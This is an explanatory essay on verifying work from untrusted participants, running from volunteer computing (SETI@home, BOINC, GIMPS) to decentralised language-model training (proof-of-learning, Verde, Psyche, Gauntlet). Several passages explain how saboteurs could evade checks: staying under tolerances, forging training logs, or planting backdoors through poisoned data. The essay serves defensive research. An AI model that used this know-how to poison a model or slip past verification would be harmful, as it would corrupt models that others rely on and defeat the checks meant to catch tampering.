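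By May 2001, fewer than 1% of SETI@home tasks showed signs of tampering, but cleaning up the data took a significant part of the project's resources. The project's director, David Anderson, later said that cheating had recently increased, according to Neowin's *SETI@home to investigate "cheating"*. He had few staff to deal with it, and they were busy analysing data and writing new software that would resist cheats.

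distributed.net had similar trouble. Feiri, in *distributed.net*, a set of slides about the project, mentions hacked programs and floods of bogus results. nullset (2000), in *Distributed.Net-Why Isn't ALL Of The Source Open?*, reports that the project kept part of its code secret to make faking harder, while admitting that this wasn't secure. Even genuine work could earn false credit. spoilt.jesus (2006), in *Sending exact replicas of Distributed.net's worked OGR project files*, claimed that participants could raise their totals by submitting the same finished file several times.

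Some projects relied on numbers that participants reported about themselves. In *What happened with the credits here?* (2006), David E K, an administrator of the protein-research project Rosetta@home, describes finding a computer whose reported speed was about 1,000 times too high. He divided the owner's credit by 1,000, then decided to delete the account when another machine with impossible figures appeared. He didn't know whether the owner had falsified the figures on purpose. Agora has a similar weakness, because it weights each machine's contribution by the number of examples the machine reports.

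The coordinator can also be at fault. During distributed.net's contest to break the cipher CS-Cipher, a server error forced the project to repeat about 25% of the search, as meisenst reported in *distributed.net Contest Setback*. The search succeeded on 16 January 2000, according to distributed.net's page *CSC Project*. In another distributed.net contest, a computer in Tokyo found the winning key on 14 July 2002, but nobody noticed until 12 August because scripts on the server were broken, according to Boing Boing's *Distributed.net cracks the RC5-64 cipher* (2002).

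### Sending each task to several machines

SETI@home moved in 2005 to BOINC, the software that Anderson's team wrote for volunteer projects in general. According to *The Einstein@Home search for radio pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 discovery* (2013), BOINC's basic rule is to treat everything except the project's own servers as unreliable, "even maliciously so". The server sends each task to two computers with different owners. If the results agree, it accepts one and credits both owners. If they disagree, or one doesn't arrive by the deadline, the server sends the task to another computer. It continues until it has a set number of matching results, called a quorum, or reaches a limit on attempts.

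The table shows how well this works in the worst case, where saboteurs cheat on every task and all send the same false answer.

| Matching results required | Average runs per task, 10% saboteurs | False results accepted, 10% saboteurs | False results accepted, 40% saboteurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 10% | 40% |
| 2 | 2.2 | 2.8% | 35% |
| 3 | 3.3 | 0.9% | 32% |

Voting reduces errors quickly when saboteurs are rare, but hardly at all when they are common. The computer scientist Luis Sarmenta drew the same conclusion in *Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms for Volunteer Computing Systems* (2001), and added that voting always at least doubles the work.

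Cheats who don't coordinate do much worse than the table suggests, because two invented answers rarely match. An exception is a task that nearly always has the same answer. *BOINC* (Anderson, 2019) gives the example of testing whether numbers are prime. Most aren't, so a cheat could always answer "no" and usually get credit. It suggests having the program also return a number that depends on the intermediate steps.

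Coordinated cheaters need to receive both copies of a task to get a false result accepted. An attacker with a share p of the machines receives both with a probability of about p². With 0.1% of the machines, this happens for about one task in a million. BOINC doesn't send two copies of a task to the same account, but one person can have several accounts.

### When honest results differ

Two honest computers may give slightly different answers because processors and math libraries round numbers differently. SETI@home therefore treated two results as matching if their frequencies were within 0.1 Hz and quantities such as signal power were within 1%. Each BOINC project can write its own matching test.

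Tolerances don't work for simulations in which tiny differences grow. LHC@home, which simulates particles in an accelerator, had this problem. According to a post in the forum thread *Not open source or have I missed it?* (2005), the arithmetic had to match to the last of 80 bits on every type of computer, and early results had sometimes varied a lot. The team put great effort into making the program behave identically everywhere, which is why, according to the post, it didn't let volunteers compile their own versions.

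BOINC offers a simpler solution, called homogeneous redundancy. It sorts computers into classes whose members should produce identical results, and sends every copy of a task to the same class. One of its two standard schemes sorts by operating system and processor manufacturer, and the other also sorts by processor model. A project can also require all copies of a task to use the same version of its program, because versions for graphics chips and ordinary processors may give valid results that don't match.

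Sending all copies of a task to machines of the same class makes it possible to compare their results exactly, but leaves fewer machines to do the checking. Suppose an attacker owns 0.1% of all machines but 10% of those in a rare class. If the attacker receives the first copy of a task in that class, the chance of also receiving the second is about 10% instead of 0.1%. If all copies run the same version of the software, a bug in that version can also produce the same wrong answer in every copy.

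### Checking trusted machines less often

Replication originally halved SETI@home's effective computing power. Adaptive replication reduced the loss to a few percent by checking reliable machines less often. According to Anderson, the server counts each machine's consecutive verified results, with a separate count for each version of the program because a computer may be reliable on its main processor but not on its graphics chip. Once the count passes a threshold, the server replicates only some of the machine's tasks, with a probability that approaches zero as the count grows. In SETI@home, a machine that failed a check lost its trusted status until it had returned enough valid results.

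Anderson reports that this keeps the share of false results low even with malicious volunteers. It is much less effective against an attacker who wants a particular false result accepted, because that attacker can work honestly for months and then cheat when checks are rarest. If the server is replicating one in 100 tasks by then, the false result has a 99% chance of being accepted.

### Spot checks and credibility

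Sarmenta proposed testing participants instead of repeating every task. In a spot check, the server gives a participant a task whose answer it already knows, or checks a result itself. If the server checks a share q of tasks at random and a participant fakes a share s, the chance of catching it within n tasks is

$$1-(1-qs)^n$$

If the server checks 5% of tasks and a participant fakes 20% of its results, each task has a 1% chance of exposing the participant. The server has about an 87% chance of catching the participant within 200 tasks. But a participant that fakes only one result escapes 95% of the time.

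On average, the server accepts 19 false results from a cheating participant before catching them, regardless of how often they cheat. A participant who fakes one task in 100 takes longer to catch than one who fakes every task, but the average number of false results accepted is the same.

Checks become more powerful if the server can discard everything a caught cheat has ever sent. Faking more tasks then does more damage but also makes it more likely that the server will discard them all. If a share f of participants are saboteurs, their best strategy leaves a share of false results of at most about

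$$\frac{f}{1-f}\cdot\frac{1}{e\,q\,n}$$

where e is about 2.72. With 10% saboteurs and 5% of tasks checked, the limit is 0.4% after 200 tasks per participant and 0.08% after 1,000. *Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms for Volunteer Computing Systems* therefore describes the error as falling in inverse proportion to the amount of work, for a small extra cost. But this works only if expelled cheats can't return under new names.

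Sarmenta combined spot checks with voting by giving each result a credibility, an estimate of the probability that it is correct. The server accepts a result once its credibility is high enough and otherwise sends out another copy. For a participant that has passed k checks, the formula above gives a credibility of about 1 − f/((1 − f)ek). With 10% saboteurs, a participant that has passed 20 checks has a credibility of 99.8%, while a newcomer's is 90%. Several matching results with credibilities $c_i$ have a combined credibility of

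$$\frac{\prod_i c_i}{\prod_i c_i + \prod_i (1-c_i)}$$

If the project requires 99% credibility, the experienced participant's result is enough by itself. Two matching results from newcomers reach only 98.8%, so the server needs a third, which raises it to 99.9%.

The calculation assumes that participants cheat independently. If one attacker owned all three new accounts, the server would still calculate 99.9% for an answer the attacker had made up. Sarmenta studied voting, spot checks and credibility with simulated saboteurs on Bayanihan, a volunteer system that ran in web browsers, so the results can't show how real saboteurs would react to the scheme.

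### Planted answers

Spot checks fail if participants recognise them. In 2001, Philippe Golle and Ilya Mironov of Stanford University proposed a way to hide the test inside an ordinary task. Suppose a participant has to search a block of keys for the one that produces a given ciphertext. The server picks ten keys from the block, encrypts the same text with each, and adds the ten outputs to the list of targets. The participant must report every key that produces any of the targets.

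A participant who skips 20% of the block has an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of finding all ten planted keys. The server performs ten encryptions for the test, while the participant may perform billions for the search. The number of planted keys must stay secret, or a participant could stop after finding the last one.

A similar idea had come up on a cryptography mailing list four years earlier. Steve Reid, quoted in Shostack's *Checking for cheaters in distributed challenges* (1997), suggested that participants also report near misses, keys whose output partly resembles the text they are looking for. If one key in 2²⁰ is a near miss, a block of 2²⁸ keys contains about 256, and a participant who searched only half of the block would find about 128. The server can check each reported near miss with a single decryption. According to Feiri, distributed.net's defences include near-miss reports and checks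 on how the near misses are distributed.

Near misses prove that the participant did the search, but the participant could still hide the winning key. Planted keys make hiding it riskier if the participant can't tell them from the real target. In a public contest, the participant can tell them apart because everyone knows the ciphertext that carries the prize.

Szajda, Lawson and Owen (2003) extended planted data to more kinds of task. For calculations in which each step needs the previous step's result, they instead shared tasks among a larger number of machines than there were tasks. Both methods added much less computation than doing every task twice.

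### From double checks to proofs

The Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search (GIMPS), one of the earliest volunteer computing projects, found a very efficient way to check a chain of dependent steps, and model training is also such a chain. GIMPS looks for primes of the form M = 2^p − 1. Its traditional test starts with 4, squares it, subtracts 2, keeps the remainder after division by M, and repeats this p − 2 times. M is prime exactly when the final result is zero. With p around 100 million, the test takes about 100 million squarings, and a mistake at any step almost always makes the final result wrong.

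As in Anderson's example, a report of "not prime" doesn't prove that a participant ran the test. Participants therefore also reported the last digits of their final number, and GIMPS had a second participant repeat the whole test to see whether the digits matched, which doubled the work.

In 2020, GIMPS began to use proofs based on a method by the cryptographer Krzysztof Pietrzak. The new test starts with 3 and squares it p times, again keeping only the remainder. If M is prime, the result is 9. For M = 31, where p is 5, the numbers are 3, 9, 19, 20, 28 and 9, so 31 passes. (A few non-primes pass too, so GIMPS confirms every apparent discovery with the older test.)

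Suppose a participant claims that squaring x a total of T times gives y. It also reports the number μ that it reached halfway. This splits the claim in two: T/2 squarings lead from x to μ, and T/2 lead from μ to y. The verifier combines the two claims with a random number r:

$$(x^r\mu)^{2^{T/2}} = \mu^r y \pmod M$$

If the original claim is true, both sides are equal. If it is false, they almost never are, because the participant couldn't predict r when it chose μ and y. Checking the combined claim takes half as many squarings as checking the original one.

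In the small example, four squarings lead from 3 to 28, and the halfway number is 19. With r = 2, the left side starts from 3² × 19, which leaves a remainder of 16. Squaring that twice gives 8, then 2. The right side, 19² × 28, also leaves 2. If the participant had claimed 27 instead of 28, the right side would have left 13.

The verifier can halve the combined claim again in the same way. After eight halvings, only 1/256 of the squarings remain, so checking a test of 100 million squarings takes about 390,000. GIMPS thereby cut verification from 100% of the original work to roughly 0.4%, plus the work of making and combining the halfway numbers.

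The method depends on exact arithmetic and on the fact that squaring the product of two numbers gives the same result as multiplying their squares. A training step lacks such a property. It mixes many kinds of operation and rounds after most of them, so the verifier can't merge two halves of a training run into one shorter run. Proofs exist for arbitrary programs, but they require far more computation.

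### Volunteers who trained game engines

The closest precedents for training with strangers are Leela Chess Zero, which began in 2018, and KataGo, a Go program whose public training run began in 2020. Participants download the current neural network, have it play games against itself, and upload the games. Central machines then use the games to update the weights. INTELLECT-2 later divided its work the same way, except that participants generated rollouts instead of games.

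A server can easily check that the moves in a game are legal and that the reported winner won. It is much harder to check that the current network chose those moves after the required amount of search. A participant who searches less can produce more games per hour and appear to contribute more, but the games are worse training data. The server can't check the amount of search or the network used just by playing the game again, because self-play includes random choices. It would have to fix those choices in advance and allow for rounding differences between graphics chips.

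Both projects had some protection even without such a check. Each game is a tiny part of the training data, and matches against earlier networks show whether a new one plays better, though volunteers' machines also play many of those matches. The strong engines these projects produced show that self-play training can survive ordinary faults and some careless participants. They aren't evidence that it can survive a backdoor, because an attacker might teach the network to blunder in one rare position that test matches would hardly ever reach.

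### Checking a training step

Volunteer projects could check results slowly because their tasks were independent. If SETI@home discovered a false result a month late, it could delete it and send the task out again. In training, every participant builds on previously accepted updates. If an audit exposes a false update ten rounds later, subtracting it doesn't restore the model, because everyone has computed ten rounds of updates from altered weights. The coordinator has to accept the damage or return to a saved copy and repeat the ten rounds. Sarmenta's stronger guarantee requires discarding everything a caught cheat ever sent, which could mean repeating most of the run. BOINC wasn't built for this kind of work. Anderson notes that it has no direct support for jobs that depend on each other and can't minimize the time needed to finish a set of jobs.

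Planted tasks also lose most of their advantage in model training. A server can prepare thousands of planted keys with little computation and use them at any time, but the correct update for a batch of text depends on the current weights, so an answer prepared in one round is out of date in the next. Preparing each planted task would take the coordinator as much computation as completing it takes the participant, so the coordinator could repeat a randomly chosen participant's work instead.

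Checking an update by repeating the work requires deciding how closely the two results must agree. Rounding differences can grow over the 30 local steps between exchanges in a run like Covenant-72B, so the tolerance can't be too tight. A SETI@home volunteer who shifted a signal's power by 0.5% would pass the check and affect one measurement. But a participant in a training run could make a small shift in the same direction every round, and those shifts would add up. Grouping identical GPUs allows a tighter tolerance, but an open run may not have enough machines of each type.

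Random audits transfer well to model training if the coordinator also limits how much each update can change the model. In the earlier example of norm clipping, an attacker needed 200 rounds to push a weight to its target. If the coordinator audits 5% of updates, the attacker's chance of getting through 200 rounds undetected is about 0.004%. Without clipping, the attacker needs only one round and succeeds 95% of the time. The audit must also confirm that the participant trained on the assigned text and not on poisoned text.

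Rosetta@home's administrator could correct false credit by dividing a number by 1,000, but a run that pays participants can't easily recover money it has paid out. It can, however, demand a deposit to discourage faking. Suppose a task pays $1.20 and costs $1 in computing, so an honest participant earns $0.20. If 5% of tasks are audited, a participant who fakes the task has a 95% chance of keeping the full $1.20 and a 5% chance of losing both the payment and the deposit. Faking then pays less than honest work if the deposit is more than $18.80. If only 1% are audited, the deposit has to be more than $98.80.

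A deposit of this size deters free-riders but not saboteurs. At a 5% audit rate, a saboteur who sends one false update risks $18.80 but loses only $0.94 on average.

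## Verifying that a remote machine did the training it claims

Audits and deposits work only if the auditor can tell a correct update from a false one. SETI@home's server could do this by comparing a few numbers. A training result may contain billions of numbers that depend on the program, the data and the starting weights, so the participant's claim has to specify all three.

Suppose a participant starts from weights $W_0$ and takes T steps. At step t it uses a batch of examples $x_t$ and settings $s_t$, such as the learning rate and the seed for any random numbers. If g is one step of the agreed program, the participant claims that

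$$W_{t+1} = g(W_t, x_t, s_t) \quad \text{for } t = 0, 1, \dots, T-1$$

and that the result it submits is $W_T$. In a round of Covenant-72B, $W_0$ was the shared model, T was 30, and the organisers assigned the text. An auditor can check the claim by repeating all 30 steps, but that takes as much computation as the original work.

### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to verify training by checking only part of the work. As it trains, the participant keeps a log of the weights every k steps and, for every step, the settings, the examples used and a fingerprint of those examples. It then encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp, which prevents anyone else from claiming the same log first.

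The verifier picks a saved set of weights $W_t$, repeats the next k steps on the recorded examples and gets $W'_{t+k}$. It accepts this part of the log if

$$d(W_{t+k}, W'_{t+k}) \le \delta$$

where d is a measure of distance and δ is a tolerance. To save work, it checks only the largest changes in each pass through the data. Genuine training mostly moves in small steps, so Jia and colleagues expected a forged log to contain a suspicious jump somewhere. If a pass has 390 steps and the verifier checks five segments of 12 steps, it repeats about 15% of the work.

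The tolerance is necessary because repeating the same training honestly doesn't produce exactly the same weights. Jia and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 78,000 steps, then repeated the training from the same starting weights with the same batches. On a scale where 1 is the distance between two independently trained models, the two runs differed by 0.001 after one step and by 0.96 at the end. Software settings that remove some of the randomness reduced the final difference to 0.57, but they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. A verifier therefore has to compare short segments of training.

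Jia and colleagues argued that forging a log would take at least as much computation as training the model. They analyzed several forging strategies to support this, but had no proof that covered every possible strategy.

### Why the tolerance is the weak point

In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, Zhang and colleagues (2021) said their attacks could forge an acceptable log with less computation than training. The designers of proof-of-learning, joined by a new lead author, responded in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022). They found that the earlier attacks either didn't work or needed loose settings that the verifier could tighten. But they also found attacks that took less computation and worked with the original settings.

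A fixed tolerance fails when the recorded changes are small. Suppose a genuine segment moves the weights by a distance of 1, hardware noise adds up to 0.01, and the verifier sets the tolerance δ at 0.05. This is a strict test for that segment. But if the recorded change and the verifier's repeat both have a length of 0.02, they can be at most 0.04 apart, even if they point in opposite directions, so the verifier would accept the segment whatever the participant had done.

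Fang and colleagues tested a tolerance that shrinks with the update. The distance between the recorded and repeated updates must be smaller than the length of the shorter one. This stopped every attack known at the time, but the test is still loose, because two updates pointing almost 60 degrees apart can pass it.

If the verifier checks only the largest changes, a participant who knows this can do the work behind those changes and fake the rest. The verifier can avoid this by choosing random segments after the participant has submitted the log, but it may then miss a single false segment. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can design a provably robust version without a better understanding of how noise affects training.

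Participants in an open run have less freedom than this, because the organisers set the starting weights, the learning rate and the data. These constraints rule out many forgeries by participants who want to skip the work, but they don't stop a saboteur who trains properly and then shifts the result by slightly less than δ in every round.

### Testing which data the participant used

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) focuses on the training data. In its method, the trainer commits before training to a random seed that determines the random choices made in training, so the trainer can't search afterwards for choices that fit a forged history.

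The verifier also checks whether the saved models show signs of recent training on the claimed examples. For a while after training on a batch, a model has a lower loss on it than on similar text it hasn't seen. Suppose a model's loss is 3.0 on unseen text and 2.9 on the batch it trained on just before it was saved. If its loss on the claimed batch is also 3.0, it probably didn't train on that batch. Gauntlet relies on the same effect when it compares a participant's assigned text with other text. Choi and colleagues report that their methods caught a wide variety of attacks, including all the published attacks on proof-of-learning.

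The test relies on a kind of overfitting that may not always occur, as *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) points out. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) adds that the test requires the trainer to know all the data in advance, so it doesn't suit reinforcement learning. A participant who trains on the assigned batch and adds a few poisoned examples would probably also pass, since the model would still overfit to the batch.

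### Why two honest machines disagree

The verifier needs a tolerance for differences because honest machines don't always produce exactly the same numbers. Computers round after each operation, so machines that do the same operations in a different order can get different results.

Suppose a calculator keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 100 and 0.4 first, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

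A GPU splits long sums among thousands of processing threads. The split depends on the number and size of its computing units, and delays in fetching data from memory can also change the order of the additions. With the right software settings, Srivastava and colleagues got identical results each time they repeated a run on the same type of GPU. Runs on three different types produced three different models. Such models may have similar overall accuracy but give different answers to many individual inputs.

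### Recording the rounding

Srivastava and colleagues removed these differences by calculating with extra digits and rounding them away after each layer of the network. Suppose the trainer and the auditor both round every result to a whole number. If the trainer gets 7.0002 and the auditor gets 6.9999, both round to 7 and the difference disappears. But if the trainer gets 2.4999 and the auditor gets 2.5001, they round to 2 and 3, which makes the difference much larger.

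The trainer therefore records that it rounded 2.4999 down, and the auditor also rounds down. The trainer gives no instruction for values close to a whole number, because it would round 7.0002 down to 7, but an auditor with 6.9999 who followed "down" would get 6.

With this method, the results matched exactly across all three types of GPU. Srivastava and colleagues trained an image classifier with 23 million parameters from scratch and fine-tuned the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

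The main drawback is the size of the log. For GPT-2, the compressed log took about 20 megabytes per step, although each step covered only 512 tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word). If the log grows in proportion to the text, a million tokens would need about 40 gigabytes. The auditor used almost none of the log, because it had to correct only about 21 values per step.

A dishonest trainer could also record false rounding directions. With n rounding choices, it could select from up to $2^n$ slightly different models. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this isn't enough to plant a backdoor of the trainer's choosing, because all of these models come from the agreed data and settings. They leave a full analysis to later work.

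### Fixing the order of arithmetic

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) instead makes every machine add numbers in the same order. Most of the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication, in which each output is a long sum of products. Verde's software, RepOps, computes different outputs in parallel on a GPU but adds the products within each output one after another. It produces identical results on any hardware that follows the same rounding standard, so the trainer doesn't have to log rounding decisions.

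Using less parallel computation makes training slower. The table shows how much longer training took than with ordinary software.

| Model | Parameters | GPU | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, training | 66 million | T4 (16 GB) | 258% |
| DistilBERT, training | 66 million | A100 (40 GB) | 312% |
| Llama, training | 1 billion | T4 (16 GB) | 374% |
| Llama, training | 1 billion | A100 (40 GB) | 67% |
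| Llama, fine-tuning | 8 billion | A100 (80 GB) | 126% |

The two Llama models did better on the larger GPUs, partly because large matrices keep a GPU busy even with less parallel work. But these tests used 32-bit numbers for both versions. Developers often train with 16-bit numbers, which are faster, so the slowdown compared with normal practice would probably be greater. RepOps also works only when each participant trains on a single GPU, so it couldn't check participants in Covenant-72B, who each needed at least eight.

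### Finding the first disagreement

Once honest results match exactly, a referee with very little computing power can settle a dispute between two powerful machines. Arun and colleagues credit the idea to a 2013 paper by Canetti and colleagues. Two participants do the same training, and each sends the referee a hash (a short fingerprint) of its final weights. If the hashes match, the referee accepts the result. Otherwise, at least one participant is wrong, and the referee looks for the first point where the two disagree.

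Suppose the run had a million steps. Both participants started from the same weights, so they agree at step 0 and disagree at step 1,000,000. The referee asks for their hashes at step 500,000. If these match, the first disagreement is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first half. Each comparison halves the range. After ten comparisons fewer than 1,000 steps remain, and after 20 the referee has found one step that both participants began with the same weights and ended with different ones. In general, finding one step among n takes

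$$\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$$

comparisons. This method is called bisection.

A single step of a large model is still too much work for a weak referee, but it consists of many smaller operations, such as multiplying two matrices. If there are 10,000 of them in a fixed order, another 14 comparisons find the first operation on which the participants disagree. The referee obtains the inputs, checks them against the hashes, and runs that one operation. Any participant who reported a different output was wrong. To settle the whole dispute, the referee compares short hashes 34 times and runs one operation. In a round with 30 steps, as in Covenant-72B, finding the step would take five comparisons instead of 20.

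A participant could cheat by reporting a correct output for false inputs, so each participant must also include hashes of the inputs. The inputs to the disputed operation come from the starting weights, the training data or earlier operations on which both sides agree, so the referee can trace a false input to its source without calculating anything. The participants must also answer the referee's questions. Under the rules of Srivastava and colleagues, a trainer who refuses to reveal a hash in time fails the audit.

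Saving the weights after each of a million steps would take too much storage, so in Verde, participants save a limited number of checkpoints and send all their hashes at once. The referee identifies the first segment where the participants' hashes disagree, and they repeat that segment with more closely spaced checkpoints. With 100 checkpoints at each level, three levels are enough for a million steps, and the participants repeat about 1% of the training. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the saved weights take up a few terabytes. With 20 checkpoints at each level, the weights take up only a few hundred gigabytes, but the participants have to repeat over 5% of the training.

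### The need for one honest party

Bisection guarantees the right answer if at least one of the participants who did the work is honest, even if all the others collude. Voting requires an honest majority, which is a stronger assumption. If nobody is honest, the referee may accept a false result, and it won't detect a problem if two dishonest participants send the same false hash. This is easy when one person owns both machines.

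Verde also requires at least twice as much computation, because two participants do the same work. With RepOps on the larger GPU, running the 1-billion-parameter training twice takes 3.3 times as much computation as one ordinary run. Srivastava and colleagues avoid much of this extra computation by repeating training only when a client suspects a problem, but someone then has to notice the problem and pay an honest auditor.

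Auditors may be harder to find when almost everyone in a run is honest, because an auditor who is paid only for catching cheats will earn almost nothing and may stop checking. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that participants need to be paid for taking part in disputes, but don't propose a payment scheme. They also warn that machines in the same datacentre may fail together.

Verde hasn't yet become a standard part of open training. The current developer documentation of Gensyn, where most of Verde's authors worked, describes reproducible software for running finished models and lists the company's testnet products as paused.

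### Cryptographic proofs

Zero-knowledge proofs, which RoFL uses to show that an update is small, can also show that a participant did the training it claims, so the coordinator doesn't need a second participant to repeat the work. The participant turns its calculation into a set of equations and produces a short proof that it knows numbers that satisfy all of them. This is much harder than proving that an update is small, because the equations must cover every operation in training.

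Arun and colleagues estimate that producing such a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a system from 2024, needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image classifier. Srivastava and colleagues give 22 minutes for Kaizen, for a model with 10 million parameters and a batch of 16 images. Their own method took six seconds for a comparable step, including the audit. At 15 minutes per step, a round of 30 steps would take Kaizen seven and a half hours to prove, for a model with about 1/7,000 as many parameters as Covenant-72B.

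The time needed to prove a training step depends on the network and the kind of proof. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes zkDL, which uses GPUs to prove a step in under a second for a network of 10 million parameters. The paper notes that most early proofs of training covered much simpler models, such as decision trees. *ZKBoost* (2026) continues the work on such models with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees.

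Liang and colleagues handle much larger models by having the trainer prove the finished model's loss on test text instead. The trainer commits to the weights before an auditor chooses the text, so it can't adjust them to fit the test. The proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times cover the main operations but not the complete system.

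A proof of how well a model performs does not show how the trainer made it, so a trainer who had copied the model or planted a backdoor could still produce a valid proof. In an open run, anyone can download the weights and measure the loss directly, so the proof would mainly help companies that keep their models secret.

### Protected hardware

A trusted execution environment, the protected hardware that Google uses for its keyboard, can also verify a participant's training. If the program inside it records hashes of the data and the starting weights, the processor can sign a statement that covers the whole claim, without a second training run or a lengthy proof. The coordinator has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's security.

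Srivastava and colleagues say that training on Nvidia's H100 is slower in protected mode, but don't give a figure. They are more concerned that an attacker who extracts the secret signing key from even one GPU can produce false statements that everyone else will accept. This is a serious risk in an open run, because participants have physical control of their machines and can attack them for as long as they like.

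Google's keyboard system is less exposed because Google runs the protected machines itself. An open run that required this hardware would also exclude most consumer GPUs.

The table compares the methods that check a calculation exactly or prove its result.

| Method | Largest model | Reported cost | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded rounding (Srivastava and colleagues) | 117 million | 1.2–1.4 times the training time, plus the audit | One honest auditor |
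| Fixed order of arithmetic (Arun and colleagues) | 1 billion (training), 8 billion (fine-tuning) | 1.7–4.7 times the training time for Llama, on at least two machines | One honest participant |
| Proof of a training step (Kaizen) | 10 million | 15–22 minutes per step | Secure cryptography |
| Proof of a test result (Liang and colleagues) | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the main operations | Secure cryptography |
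| Protected hardware (Google's keyboard) | 10 million | – | Secure chips and an honest manufacturer |

None of these methods has been used to check a training run as large as Covenant-72B. For open runs, repeating randomly selected work is the most practical option, and it can take much less computation than repeating everything if a deposit discourages cheating.

### How large the deposit must be

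Suppose a participant gains G by faking a piece of work, mainly because it saves the cost of computing. The auditor checks each piece with probability p and always recognises a fake. If a caught cheat loses L, cheating doesn't pay on average when

$$(1-p)\,G < p\,L \quad\Longrightarrow\quad L > \frac{1-p}{p}\,G$$

At an audit rate of 5%, a cheat's loss if caught must be more than 19 times its gain if not caught (0.95/0.05) to make cheating unprofitable. If the cheat loses only its deposit, the deposit has to be that large. The factor is 99 at an audit rate of 1% and 4 at 20%.

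In the earlier example of a task that pays $1.20 and costs $1 to compute, the deposit was only $18.80 because a caught cheat also loses the honest profit of $0.20. The deposit is much larger for the machines that Covenant-72B required. If eight B200s cost $768 a day and the auditor checks whole days of work, a 5% audit rate requires a deposit of about $14,600.

The calculation assumes that participants can't predict the audits. A participant who knows that nobody will check a certain task risks nothing by faking it, as the attacks on proof-of-learning showed. The deposit must also be larger if audits miss some fakes. If the auditor recognises only half of the fakes it checks, a 5% audit rate catches only 2.5% of all fakes, and the factor rises from 19 to 39.

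Audits can also wrongly punish honest participants. If hardware noise causes 1% of honest audits to fail and the auditor checks 5% of tasks, an honest participant will lose its deposit about once in 2,000 tasks. In the example, the deposit and the lost payment come to $20, or 5% of the $400 profit from those tasks. A volunteer who loses the deposit after the first few tasks will probably leave. A wider tolerance reduces these mistakes but lets saboteurs make larger changes without being caught.

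### What Psyche checked

Psyche, a live network built by Nous Research, was far from exact verification. Its design calls for participants to train, act as witnesses, and repeat each other's work.

Witnesses check that the other participants have shared their results. They record what they received in a Bloom filter, a compact record that can show for certain that a result is missing but occasionally indicates that one arrived when it didn't. If a participant stops responding, others report it, and after enough reports the coordinator removes it and reassigns its data. These checks detect crashes and missing results, but not false results that are shared promptly.

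To catch false results, selected participants would repeat another participant's training and compare the two updates, as LambdaClass' *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research* explains. The updates don't match exactly, partly because of rounding. Psyche's compression method adds to the differences, because each participant sends only the largest parts of its update and chooses them using its own slightly different copy of the model.

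Nous Research therefore planned to measure how similar honest updates normally are. One of its three measures, the Jaccard index, divides the number of items that two lists share by the number of distinct items across the two lists. If two participants each send 100 parts of an update and 90 are the same, the index is 90/110, or 0.82. The second measure adds up the differences between values, and the third counts the positions at which the lists differ.

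The tolerance again leaves room for tampering. Suppose honest participants normally share between 85 and 95 of their 100 parts. A saboteur who would have shared 90 can replace five of those and still share 85, which is within the normal range. Nous Research acknowledges that small, consistent changes might influence a run, and that only experiments can show by how much.

Nous Research called a practical version of verification "still an open problem" when it announced Consilience, its 40-billion-parameter training run. The witness checks presumably ran, since Psyche's design doesn't let training continue without enough witnesses, but there is no comparable evidence that participants repeated each other's work in the live run. *The Next Phase of Psyche*, which Nous Research published later, said the run had "verified" that training over the internet was possible at this scale, but this refers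 to feasibility, not the honesty of participants. The run was also whitelisted, so it didn't test how well Psyche works with strangers.

### Correct training on bad data

Even an exact check of the calculation does not catch a participant who plants a backdoor through poisoned data. Two participants who trained on the same poisoned examples with RepOps would get identical weights, so a referee would have no dispute to settle. A protected chip would also correctly confirm which program it had run.

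The organisers of an open run can prevent participants from adding their own examples by publishing a hash of the text they assign. An attacker can still put poisoned text on a public website and wait for the organisers to collect it.

A coordinator has even less control when hospitals train on private records. It can ask each hospital to commit to a hash of its records before training, which prevents the hospital from changing them later. The hash doesn't show whether the diagnoses in those records are correct.

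## Paying for useful updates instead of checking the computation

Gauntlet, the scoring system used for Templar-1B and Covenant-72B, pays participants for how their updates affect the model instead of checking their computation exactly. According to *τemplar*, Learn Bittensor's introduction to the project, participants may change the standard training program, and in practice they had to, because those who ran it unchanged lost their places.

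### Measuring the change in loss

A validator takes a random sample D of the training text and measures the loss of the shared model θ on it. It then applies participant p's pseudo-gradient $\Delta_p$ and measures the loss again:

$$\text{LossScore}_p(D) = L(\theta, D) - L(\theta - \beta\Delta_p,\, D)$$

A positive score means the update lowered the loss. The test step β is smaller than the run's learning rate because one participant's update is noisier than the average of many. Lidin and colleagues found that larger test steps were more likely to give negative scores and inconsistent rankings.

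Measuring how useful an update is takes much less computation than repeating the training that produced it. In each round of Covenant-72B, a participant trained on about 11.8 million tokens, while the validator only had to run the model on small batches of text.

Loss scores vary from round to round, even for a participant who always trains the same way, but Lidin and colleagues observed that the ranking within a round was a good guide to quality. Gauntlet therefore ranks the participants it tests in a round and uses the result to update a long-term rating for each, called LossRating. It does this with OpenSkill, a rating method from multiplayer games. Beating a highly rated opponent raises a rating more than beating a weak one, so the system can compare participants who never appeared in the same test.

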